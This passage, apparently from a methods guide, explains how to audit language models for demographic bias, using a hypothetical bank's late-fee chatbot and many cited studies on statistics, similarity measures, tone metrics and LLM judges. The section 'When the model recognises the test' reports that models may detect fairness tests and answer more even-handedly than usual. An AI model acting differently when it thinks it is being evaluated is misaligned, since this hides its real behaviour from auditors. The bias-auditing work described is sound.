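Planting a known disparity tests whether the scoring and the statistics can detect one. Morla and colleagues ran their analysis on a simulated model that took 25 points off the score of anyone with a name from the Black female list, and the analysis detected the penalty. They also ran it on a simulated model that ignored names, and it correctly found no gap. For the late-fee test, the tester could secretly add a payment warning to a tenth of the replies to Washington and see whether the scorers pick up the difference. The planted effect should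 be about as small as the smallest one the bank cares about, because a test that detects a huge disparity may still miss a modest one.

### When the model recognises the test

FairFund-Bench asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. When four requests were identical except for names that signalled different races, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time. The average gap between white claimants and others grew from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an equal share. Some of that growth may be noise, because FairFund-Bench averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of which group received more, so random differences could not cancel out.

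The models may have detected a bias test and responded more even-handedly than they usually would. Lukk also suggests, more charitably, that an equal split is the right answer when requests differ only in a name. Either way, the side-by-side comparison reveals little about how a model treats people when the comparison is less obvious.

The format also seemed to affect which groups the models favoured. When the models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones, but when they ranked requests together, they put Asian claimants slightly lower. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined cases from AgentFairBench with Lukk's 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated an applicant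 from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applicants, with ties allowed.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in each field and format. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage in FairFund-Bench, but shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often.

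To see how small a difference they could have detected, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity, in rank positions | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test reliably found the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the smaller two from zero. This is a problem because the ranking penalty in FairFund-Bench was only 0.067 positions. The researchers collected many more hiring rankings and could then rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's original aid requests on the same five models, both effects were in the original direction, but each could have been due to chance.

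Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. In comparable units, this was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates its results, especially since changing the wording of the instructions made no difference. Rotating the order also keeps list position from favouring any group.

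In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. Sometimes they offered a list of possible purposes, including a fairness test, and sometimes they let the model answer freely.

| What the model had seen | Called it a fairness test, from a list | Called it a fairness test, unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
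| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, no difference in race or gender | 74% | 5% |
| One application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list of answers clearly influenced the models, since they chose "fairness" for 74% of varied applications that had no demographic contrast. The free answers are more informative, although they show only what a model writes and may understate what it detects. Models seem to react to identical text more than to race. They tied the applicants every time the applications were identical or differed only in a hobby, and never when the applications varied.

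This is fairly good news for a late-fee test, which never needs to show the model Walsh and Washington together. The tester can send each request in a separate conversation, with the bank's real system prompt and a complete account record, and vary the customers' problems and histories. Every name still appears on every case, so the tester can compare the groups afterwards. The tester may also want to avoid the first names Emily and Lakisha, which are in the title of the best-known study of this kind and could help the model recognize the test.

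Realistic detail may also change the result directly. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in minimal prompts but stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. A bank that tests its model with two-line requests might therefore wrongly conclude that its instructions prevent bias in real use.

### Names and numbers leave out most of the message

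Other recent audits also found little or no bias against minority names. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models that assessed patients in pain, with identity either stated or suggested by a name. No difference remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Morla and colleagues found small differences in hiring, but white men scored lowest, at most 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. This is substantial evidence that average gaps in recent models are small for names and structured decisions.

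It is much weaker evidence about customer messages. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names are a weak signal and that their results may not apply to dialect. Dialect often had larger effects than names in the comparisons by Tonneau and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran's models could also return only whole numbers, which wouldn't show a difference like the warning in Washington's reply. Young and Matthews collected a short written explanation with each answer but didn't analyse it.

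## Telling a real difference from random variation

A model's replies vary from run to run, so an audit first has to measure how much they differ when the customer's name stays the same.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this baseline for models that make decisions about invented hospital patients. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each of 16 cases ten times, without changing the patient's description, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time.

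Most of this disagreement came from a few hard judgments. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed. The disagreement rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for adding a caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. An instruction to waive late fees "where appropriate" might make a bank's model similarly inconsistent.

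The baseline ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither size nor vendor predicted it, so a bank has to measure the baseline for its own model. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove random variation. It made three of the four models on the researchers' own computer perfectly consistent, but a model reached through an online service still gave inconsistent results in 22 of 960 comparisons.

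For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues also derive how often two replies should differ. Let p₁ be the chance that the model waives the whole fee for Walsh and p₂ the chance that it does so for Washington. Two replies to the same customer differ with probability 2p(1 − p). One reply to each customer differs with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = ½[2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₁ − p₂)²

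The first term on the right is the average of the two baselines, and the second is the square of the gap in treatment. In the earlier example, the model waived the whole fee for Walsh 60% of the time and for Washington 50% of the time. Two replies to Walsh would differ 48% of the time and two replies to Washington 50%, for an average of 49%. A reply to Walsh and a reply to Washington would differ 50% of the time. The ten-point gap in treatment adds only one percentage point to the rate of disagreement, so counting how often a new name changes the decision is a weak test for bias. A count no higher than the baseline isn't evidence of fairness.

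The direction of the disagreements is more informative. In every 100 pairs, about 30 have a waiver only for Walsh and about 20 only for Washington. If the name made no difference, these disagreements would split evenly apart from chance. McNemar's test checks this by ignoring the pairs that agree and computing

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With 100 pairs, the split of 30 to 20 gives 1.4, which could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, a split of 120 to 80 gives 2.8. One reply per name is enough for each case, as long as there are many cases. But the test can miss effects that cancel out, for example if the model favours Walsh on late fees and Washington on disputed charges.

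### Guessing the customer from the reply

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no outcome. To compare whole replies, a tester can train a classifier to predict the customer's group from the reply's text alone. If the classifier does better than chance on replies left out of its training, the model writes differently to the two groups.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to six models in their 2025 library audit. Each model answered emails to a university librarian, such as a question about how a sports team got its name. The names on the emails signalled the sender's sex and race, and a line at the end gave the sender's role, such as undergraduate or professor. The researchers collected about 2,500 replies per model in five batches, turned each reply into a list of word frequencies, then trained three kinds of classifier on four batches and tested them on the fifth.

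| What the classifiers guessed | Accuracy by chance | Points above or below chance, across models and classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Race (six groups) | 16.7% | −0.95 to 2.33 |
| Sex | 50% | −0.36 to 5.00 |
| Role (six groups) | 16.7% | 4.61 to 37.73 |

The role results serve as a positive control. After correction for the number of tests, only Llama 3.1 8B showed any significant difference by race or sex. The researchers couldn't trace the difference by race to any particular word. The difference by sex came from "Dear", which appeared in 66.2% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men.

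A follow-up by Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, used the three smaller models and added requests to public libraries, such as how to upload a résumé. None of the 18 tests for race was significant. The "Dear" difference reappeared in the university replies but not in the public library ones. But the average lengths of the university replies match the earlier audit exactly for all three models, so the university results are probably a new analysis of the same replies, not a replication.

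These results rule out less than they seem to, because accuracy close to chance can hide a sizeable difference in one word. A rule that guesses "woman" whenever a reply contains "Dear" would be right about 59% of the time on Llama's university replies in the follow-up, while the best trained classifier reached only 55.8%. Each significance test also used just five accuracy figures, one per batch, so only a very consistent margin could pass.

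Rare but serious content is even harder to catch. Suppose a tenth of the replies to Washington contained a warning about her credit record and none of the replies to Walsh did. A classifier that used only this clue, and used it perfectly, would be right just 55% of the time. The follow-up's classifiers used only the 50 most common content words, which might not include the word that mattered. The researchers call the method a first screen because replies with similar vocabulary can still differ in accuracy or depth.

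### Comparing the meaning of replies

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares replies by their claims instead of their words. Its method, FiSCo, uses a language model to split each reply into separate claims and check whether the other reply supports each one. In its basic form, the similarity of two replies is the number of supported claims in both, divided by the total number of claims in both. If the reply to Walsh contains four claims and the reply to Washington five, and each reply supports three of the other's claims, the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67.

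FiSCo then compares replies to different groups with replies to the same group. With ten replies per group, there are 100 pairs across the groups and 90 within them. The score is

(average similarity across groups − average similarity within groups) / √(s₁²/100 + s₂²/90)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of similarities. A strongly negative score means that replies to different groups have less in common than replies to the same group. This builds the baseline into the test.

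Xu and colleagues tested whether FiSCo could tell if two sets of replies were written to the same kind of customer. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative, a measure of word overlap. Measures of toxicity and sentiment mostly scored about 50%, because replies can differ in substance and still be polite. The customers in this test differed a lot, so the results don't establish that FiSCo can detect a subtle difference. In one example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years' experience.

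When Xu and colleagues used FiSCo to compare nine models, it flagged between 5% and 37% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether they varied age, gender or race. A test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of prompts even for a fair model, so the lowest figure, for gender in Claude 3 Sonnet, is not evidence of bias.

The significance test also wrongly treats its 190 similarity scores as independent. The scores come from 20 replies, each of which appears in 19 scores, so the p-values could be too small or too large. A safer approach is to shuffle the group labels among the 20 replies thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the original labels did.

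A fixed threshold on single pairs is much worse at telling a real difference from random variation. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing tool called CAFFE. It sends a model pairs of prompts, such as one about emotional sensitivity in gay men and the same one about straight men. CAFFE records a "fairness bug" if the similarity of the two answers is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.9 out of 1. On 10,858 pairs, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the time, Mistral 7B 88.5% and Llama 2 7B 92.6%.

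CAFFE has no step that measures how similar two answers to the same prompt would be, so these figures are not rates of bias. If two replies to Walsh typically had a similarity of 0.85, almost every test would fail whatever name the tester used. Different answers are also appropriate for some of the prompts, since gay and straight men may have different experiences.

The choice of similarity measure makes the problem worse. Parziale and colleagues tried three measures and kept the one that flagged the most pairs. Another, which compares numerical representations of the texts produced by the language model BERT, flagged at most 6.3% of GPT-4o mini's pairs. Flagging more pairs is better only if the flagged differences are real. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that differing answers can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgment to a human tester. Instead of applying a threshold,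 a bank could use the same similarity measure to check whether replies to Walsh and Washington are less alike than two replies to Walsh or two replies to Washington.

### Cases, names and repeated tests

Even a thousand replies to one late-fee request show only how the model treats that request. Bellibatlu and colleagues based their 8.7% baseline on 4,320 comparisons, but these came from only 16 cases. In an earlier attempt with four cases, the baseline was 13.6%, and two of the six decisions looked perfectly stable.

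The 4,320 comparisons come from only 16 cases, so they are not independent. A bootstrap that resamples whole cases accounts for this. The computer draws 16 cases at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, keeps all the replies to each case together, and recalculates the baseline. After 5,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results ran from 5.6% to 11.7%. Treating the comparisons as independent would have given a much narrower and misleading range.

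Morla and colleagues concede that AgentFairBench, with five names per group, can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of its particular names. Young and Matthews used two names per group to help separate these effects, although two names allow only a rough check. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each name in turn to see whether the result depended on any single one. They also ran a placebo test that divided names from the same demographic group into made-up groups. Any gap between those groups is a false alarm, so the test measures how often the whole procedure produces one.

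False alarms also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. This makes a false alarm unlikely, but the tester will miss more real differences.

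The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a tester reports as significant. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than (rank/m) × 0.05. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant.

Suppose the late-fee test gives p-values of 0.003 for leniency, 0.02 for pressure, 0.03 for tone and 0.20 for offers. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three results pass. Bonferroni applies the 0.0125 limit to all four, so only leniency would pass.

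### Why six groups look more different than two

Morla and colleagues found an error in their own work that other auditors could easily make. AgentFairBench submits each case under names from six groups (white, Black and Hispanic men and women). An early draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of an identical prompt. The gap across names was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers read as substantial disparity.

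The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of scores compared, even when they vary only by chance. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1. If scores vary randomly in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.13σ for two scores and 2.53σ for six. The gap across six groups would therefore be expected to be about 2.25 times the gap across two even if group made no difference, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an artefact of the number of groups.

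Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model refuses 10% of requests at random, two replies will differ 18% of the time, and a set of six will include both refusals and non-refusals 47% of the time.

The remedy is to use repeated runs to estimate how far apart six scores would be by chance, then compare the observed spread with that estimate. In new data from four models, 32 of 40 comparisons exceeded the noise under the old method, but only 10 did under the new one. Most of those 10 came from a model that gave nearly identical results across runs, so its noise was close to zero and the ratio of spread to noise meant little.

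To test whether any group consistently scored higher, they also shuffled the six group labels within each case, recalculated each group's average score, and noted the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. Shuffling within cases keeps differences in applicants' strength from being mistaken for favouritism towards a group.

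After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, four of the 34 comparisons in the main analysis were significant, all of them in hiring. In those four, the spread of scores was no larger than noise, but one group tended to come last. Two other comparisons had wide spreads but no consistent ordering. A bank that checked only the spread would have reported those two and missed the four significant ones.

### Detecting a half-point gap in waivers

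Suppose the bank's model waives the late fee in 9.0% of replies to customers with white-sounding names and 8.5% of replies to customers with Black-sounding names. These figures are close to what Priest found for monetary remedies in one comparison of writing styles. The adverse impact ratio is

rate for the less favoured group / rate for the more favoured group = 8.5 / 9.0 = 0.94

The ratio depends on how the bank defines the outcome. For refusals, the rates are 91.0% and 91.5%, a ratio of 0.99. The gap is half a percentage point either way.

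The ratio alone also doesn't measure uncertainty. With 1,000 separate messages per group, 90 waivers against 85 would give a ratio of 0.94, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.71 to 1.25. In AgentFairBench, one of the 34 ratios fell below 0.80, the cut-off in the four-fifths rule that US regulators use to screen hiring. That ratio, 0.77, came from 24 approvals in 48 replies for white men and 31 in 48 for Black women.

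How many messages would the bank need to detect the half-point gap? The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it (the test's power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each customer message goes to the model under only one name, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.090 and p₂ = 0.085, this gives

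n = 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.0778) / 0.000025 ≈ 50,000

The bank would need about 50,000 separate messages per group, or 100,000 replies in total. Detecting the ten-point gap in the earlier example (60% versus 50%) would require only about 385 messages per group.

A paired test is more efficient, because the facts of the case affect both replies. Suppose 4% of pairs disagree, with 2.25% granting the waiver only under the white-sounding name and 1.75% only under the Black-sounding one. The number of pairs needed is then

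n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [share that disagree − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.04 − 0.000025) / 0.000025 ≈ 12,500

That is 25,000 replies, a quarter as many as before. In McNemar's test, the expected split would be about 281 to 219, which gives a z of 2.8. This reduction depends on the model usually reaching the same decision for the same case. If its decisions varied enough that about 16% of pairs disagreed, the bank would need 50,000 pairs.

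The 12,500 pairs should also come from different customer messages. A bank that sends 125 messages 100 times under each name will learn a lot about how the model responds to those 125 messages, but the results may not hold for other messages.

Morla and colleagues estimate that 24 cases with two runs each would detect a shift of 0.8 times the standard deviation of run-to-run noise 98% of the time, but would detect a shift of 0.5 times that standard deviation only 66% of the time. For a follow-up, they recommend 36 cases with three runs each over 50 cases with two. Both designs need about 100 replies per group and would detect the smaller shift 97% of the time, but the third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

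### Showing that a gap is small

The bank needs an equivalence test to show that any gap is negligible, rather than just undetected. It chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and then tests whether the gap is both above −1 point and below +1 point. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

With paired messages, the standard error of the gap is

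√{[share that disagree − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n}

If the observed gap is half a point and 4% of pairs disagree, the results depend on the number of pairs as follows.

| Pairs | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Different from zero? | 90% interval, in points | Smaller than one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.74 to 1.74 | Not shown | −0.54 to 1.54 | Not shown |
| 5,000 | −0.05 to 1.05 | Not shown | 0.03 to 0.97 | Yes |
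| 12,500 | 0.15 to 0.85 | Yes | 0.21 to 0.79 | Yes |

With 1,000 pairs, the bank can't rule out either no gap or a gap of more than a point. With 12,500 pairs, it can tell that the gap is real but smaller than the margin. Reporting only the significance test would make the largest sample look like the worst result, while reporting only the equivalence test would leave out a real difference.

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin chosen. If the model waives 9% of fees, a one-point margin would allow rates of 9% and 8%, which is a modest gap. If the model waives only 1%, the same margin would allow it to waive almost no fees for one group. The bank should therefore choose the margin before it sees the results and justify it by what customers stand to lose. Priest chose margins only after seeing the main results, and therefore uses them to describe the size of a gap, not to test whether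 it matters.

### Separating profiling from arbitrariness

A bank that finds unstable decisions also needs to know where the instability comes from. Suppose its tester writes several versions of each late-fee request in the same style, gives each version several names from two groups, and sends every prompt more than once. The tester can then compare pairs of replies, starting with replies to the same prompt and letting the prompts differ in one more respect at each step. Half the average squared difference between the paired credits measures the variance at that step. The results below are invented.

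| Pairs of replies to the same case | Half the average squared difference | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | 40 | 40 from random sampling |
| Different wording, same name | 90 | 50 from wording |
| Different wording, different names in one group | 91 | 1 from particular names |
| Different wording, names from different groups | 93 | 2 from the group |

Sampling and wording, both arbitrary sources of variation, account for 97% of the variance, and the group accounts for 2%. A gap of δ dollars in every case adds δ²/2 to this measure, so an increase of 2 corresponds to a gap of $2. This gap can matter more than its share of the variance suggests, because arbitrary gains and losses largely cancel out within each group, while a $2 gap would cost one group $200,000 over 100,000 requests.

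The tester should also calculate the average gap, keeping its sign. If the average is close to zero but the group still adds 2 to the variance, the model favours one group in some cases and the other group in the rest. This pattern would recur if the tester sent the same cases again, so it isn't random.

Priest's complaint audit used a more elaborate version of this method. Priest counted an effect of style only if it appeared in both models' rewrites, and such effects explained very little of the variation. But each model wrote only one version per style, so a large part of the variation could come from either the wording of that version or an effect of style that appeared in only one model's rewrites. Priest could have separated these two sources by having each model write at least two versions per style.

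The share of variance explained by the group also depends on what else varies in the scores. Morla and colleagues originally reported that the group explained at most 0.74% of the variance, but they no longer lead with that figure. They had deliberately chosen strong and weak applicants, and the differences between those applicants made up 77% to 100% of the total variance, so almost any group effect would have looked negligible. They now compare the group effect with run-to-run noise. In the four significant hiring comparisons, the group effect's standard deviation was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise.

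Reducing arbitrariness can make a profiling effect larger. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority decision from five runs reduced Claude Haiku's inconsistency by 39%. They also note that a majority vote widens gaps between rates near 50%. In the late-fee example, a vote over five runs would raise Walsh's rate from 60% to 68% and leave Washington's at 50%. The decisions would be more consistent, but the gap would grow from 10 points to 18.

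## Measuring tone, warmth and quality of help

To test for differences statistically, an auditor has to choose measures that score each reply for tone, clarity and usefulness. Most common measures capture something narrower than their names suggest, and a reply can score well on several of them without helping the customer.

### Scoring two replies to the late-fee request

Here are two invented replies to a customer who has asked the bank to waive the $35 late fee. Each is 40 words long.

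The warm reply reads: "Thank you so much for getting in touch. We are sorry about the fee and truly appreciate your six years with us. We might be able to help. Perhaps you could call us when you have time. Please take care!"

The plain reply reads: "We have credited the full late fee to your account. The credit will appear on your statement by Friday. Your next payment is due in two weeks. To move your due date, open Account Settings and select a later day."

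| Measure | Warm reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words minus negative words | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Courtesy expressions | 3 | 0 |
| Hedging score | 0.15 | 0 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 95.1 | 84.6 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Decides the request | No | Yes |
| Gives the credit date, the next due date and a way to change it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row is a crude form of sentiment analysis that counts "thank", "appreciate", "help" and "care" as positive and "sorry" as negative. Many audits use a program called VADER, which looks up each word's emotional rating in a dictionary, adjusts for things like negation and exclamation marks, and returns a score from −1 to +1. Thanks and cheerfulness raise scores of this kind. In the hand count above, the bank's refund of the fee adds nothing to the score, though it is the best news in either reply.

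The hedging score uses a word list from *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026). Expressions of strong doubt such as "unclear" get 3 points, words like "might", "could" and "perhaps" get 2, and milder ones like "usually" get 1. The score is the total points divided by the number of words, so the warm reply scores (2 + 2 + 2) / 40 = 0.15. The score doesn't measure whether the doubt is justified. For example, "we might be able to help" is accurate if only a human agent can waive the fee. The list also includes "may", so software that ignores capitalization would count the month in "your payment is due on May 28" as a hedge.

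The two readability scores depend only on the length of sentences and words:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means easier text, while the grade level estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs. Both replies score as very easy. But shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the scores unchanged, so they don't show whether the text makes sense. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) explains another common measure, the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It measures variety of vocabulary and doesn't show whether the text makes sense either.

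If the model sent the warm reply to Washington and the plain one to Walsh, an audit of sentiment and courtesy would show it favouring Washington, even though only Walsh would have her money back. An auditor should therefore report a reply's tone separately from whether it resolves the request, because averaging the two could hide this kind of difference.

### Small differences in hedging and sentiment

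*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) used word counts to compare how two models wrote to different people. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B and a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 on 30 requests for career advice. Each request began with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", which varied by age, gender and whether the person was born in the US. This produced eight identities and 240 replies per model. A fixed format kept the replies to about 150 words.

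Neither model refused any request, so an audit of refusals would have found no difference between groups. But GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, averaging 0.73 hedges for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. Llama's average sentiment score was 0.55 for older immigrant women and 0.75 for younger immigrant men.

The hedging difference is smaller than it looks. The paper defines its measure as hedges per 100 words, but the averages it reports are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests they are simple counts averaged over 30 replies. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedges in 30 replies to the younger men and 12 in 30 to the older women, a difference of one "might" or "could" every three replies on average.

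The differences may also be due to chance. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so testing sentiment and hedging in two models takes 112 comparisons. About six of these would pass the usual 5% threshold even if identity made no difference. The paper doesn't correct for this, and its tables of the largest gaps contain only three gaps that pass. There was also only one reply per combination, so we can't tell how much the hedging would have varied for the same identity. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

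### Plainer replies to tentative requests

A larger effect appears when the customer's own style changes. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), adjectives like "lovely", and a preference for "we" over "I". They collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with these features and once without them. They then compared replies from GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models.

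Requests with woman-associated features generally got replies with shorter words and a lower reading grade level, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also slightly less formal. On a scale based on the balance of noun-like and verb-like words, its emails averaged 60.2 for the woman-associated requests and 63.1 for the others. The replies didn't differ in politeness, although the woman-associated requests were far more polite.

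Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were simply copying the style of the request. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. They also asked the models to sign the document with a typical man's or woman's name, which had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to react to the wording, and a man who writes "maybe we could" would presumably get the same plainer reply.

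The rewriting may have exaggerated the difference. In one example, the direct request was to "compose an email", while the other began "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second offered to help before giving a draft. A chatty opening like that can lower the formality score even if the email itself is just as formal. Raters also found the woman-associated requests less realistic, scoring them 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the others.

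The evidence that these replies make anyone look less competent is weaker still. The trade press article *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge chose the output for the male-associated requests "most of the time". This is true only if ties are excluded. In the 103 valid comparisons of competence reported in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 chose the male-associated version 25 times and the woman-associated version 11 times, and rated the other 67 as ties.

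How to interpret a score also depends on the reply's purpose. Simpler wording might weaken a cover letter but would usually improve a reply about a late fee. The auditor needs to decide whether a higher or lower score is worse before looking at the results, since they could otherwise interpret a lower reading grade level as either condescension or good service.

### Replaying real chats with a model as judge

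Word counts would miss a difference in substance, such as ChatGPT suggesting education projects for "ECE" in one reply and engineering projects in another. An LLM judge can compare the meaning of the replies. The OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues was the first large fairness evaluation to use an LLM judge on real chats.

The researchers started with the first message of real ChatGPT conversations, after removing personal information. A model sorted a sample of 10,000 messages into topics, which the researchers narrowed to nine domains and 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter. They then sent the messages to the chatbot again with different stored names, chosen to suggest a man or a woman and an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white user. The cue was realistic because ChatGPT had access to a stored name in about 15% of chats at the time.

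GPT-4o rated replies on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness. It also described recurring differences between the replies to two groups in phrases such as "gives simpler explanations", and marked which replies fitted each phrase. Using a model as the judge also meant that fewer people had to read private chats.

To look for harmful stereotypes, the judge compared two replies to the same message, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without being told which was which. It could answer that giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, that the reverse would be, or that neither would. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first. In an earlier version, they told the judge who had received each reply, and it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype,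 often even after they swapped the groups.

The final score is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype minus the share that fit its reverse. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects to women 50% of the time and to men 10% of the time, and engineering projects otherwise. In a random pair, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. The score is 40%, the same as the gap between the 50% and 10% rates. If both groups got education projects half the time, each kind of pair would occur 25% of the time and the subtraction would give zero, so random variation wouldn't count as bias.

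The models tested are now old. Across 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o mini, the judge's quality ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes averaged well under 1% in every domain. They were most common in open-ended writing, especially stories, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. The judge also rated the language in replies to women's names as more "layman-friendly" in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

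The most useful part of the study for other auditors is its check of GPT-4o as a judge. Crowd workers rated reply pairs from public chats, following essentially the same instructions as GPT-4o.

| Stereotypes compared | Correlation between judge and people | Judge and people agreed on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white users | 0.67 | 74% |
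| Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge was a good substitute for people on gender but a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users, so a finding of no bias against Hispanic users would have been weak evidence that people would find none. Using a judge from another company didn't generally help, although the largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic users. GPT-4o's labels for style, such as simple language, also agreed only weakly with people's, which makes the 53% figure the least reliable result in the study.

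Eloundou and colleagues changed only the name. They point out that people from different groups also write differently, and their method would not detect differences in the replies caused by how customers write.

### Whether the answer is right

Many customer questions have a correct answer, which makes quality much easier to measure. Harvey and colleagues took advantage of this in their audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They took 30 questions that Amazon had published as examples of what customers ask and put each one into standard American, Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They wrote each version at four levels of formality, from correct punctuation to typos, which made 720 prompts. They submitted these by hand through the Amazon app. Rufus consistently gave the same answer to a repeated prompt, so they asked each question once.

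The researchers recorded two kinds of failure. They classed a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or reported that it lacked some information. They classed it as incorrect if it contained a false statement or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product page. For example, when a typo turned "OLED" into "Olde", Rufus described the vintage look of "Olde TVs".

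Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often to prompts in those two dialects and in African American English. Typos widened the differences. When both versions had typos, prompts in Singaporean English still got more incorrect answers than those in standard English, so careless typing alone doesn't explain the gap.

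Many of the errors came from leaving out the verb "to be", an omission common in both African American and Singaporean English. Rufus got 6 of 108 answers (6%) wrong when asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" or a similar question about another product. When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it got 25 of 36 (69%) wrong. Instead of answering, it searched for other products.

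This is stronger evidence of harm than a difference in hedging, because the customer asked a simple question and didn't get an answer. But the 144 prompts behind the two percentages are all versions of six product questions, so the rates might differ for other questions. The narrow cause makes the problem easier to fix, since Amazon could train Rufus on questions without the verb.

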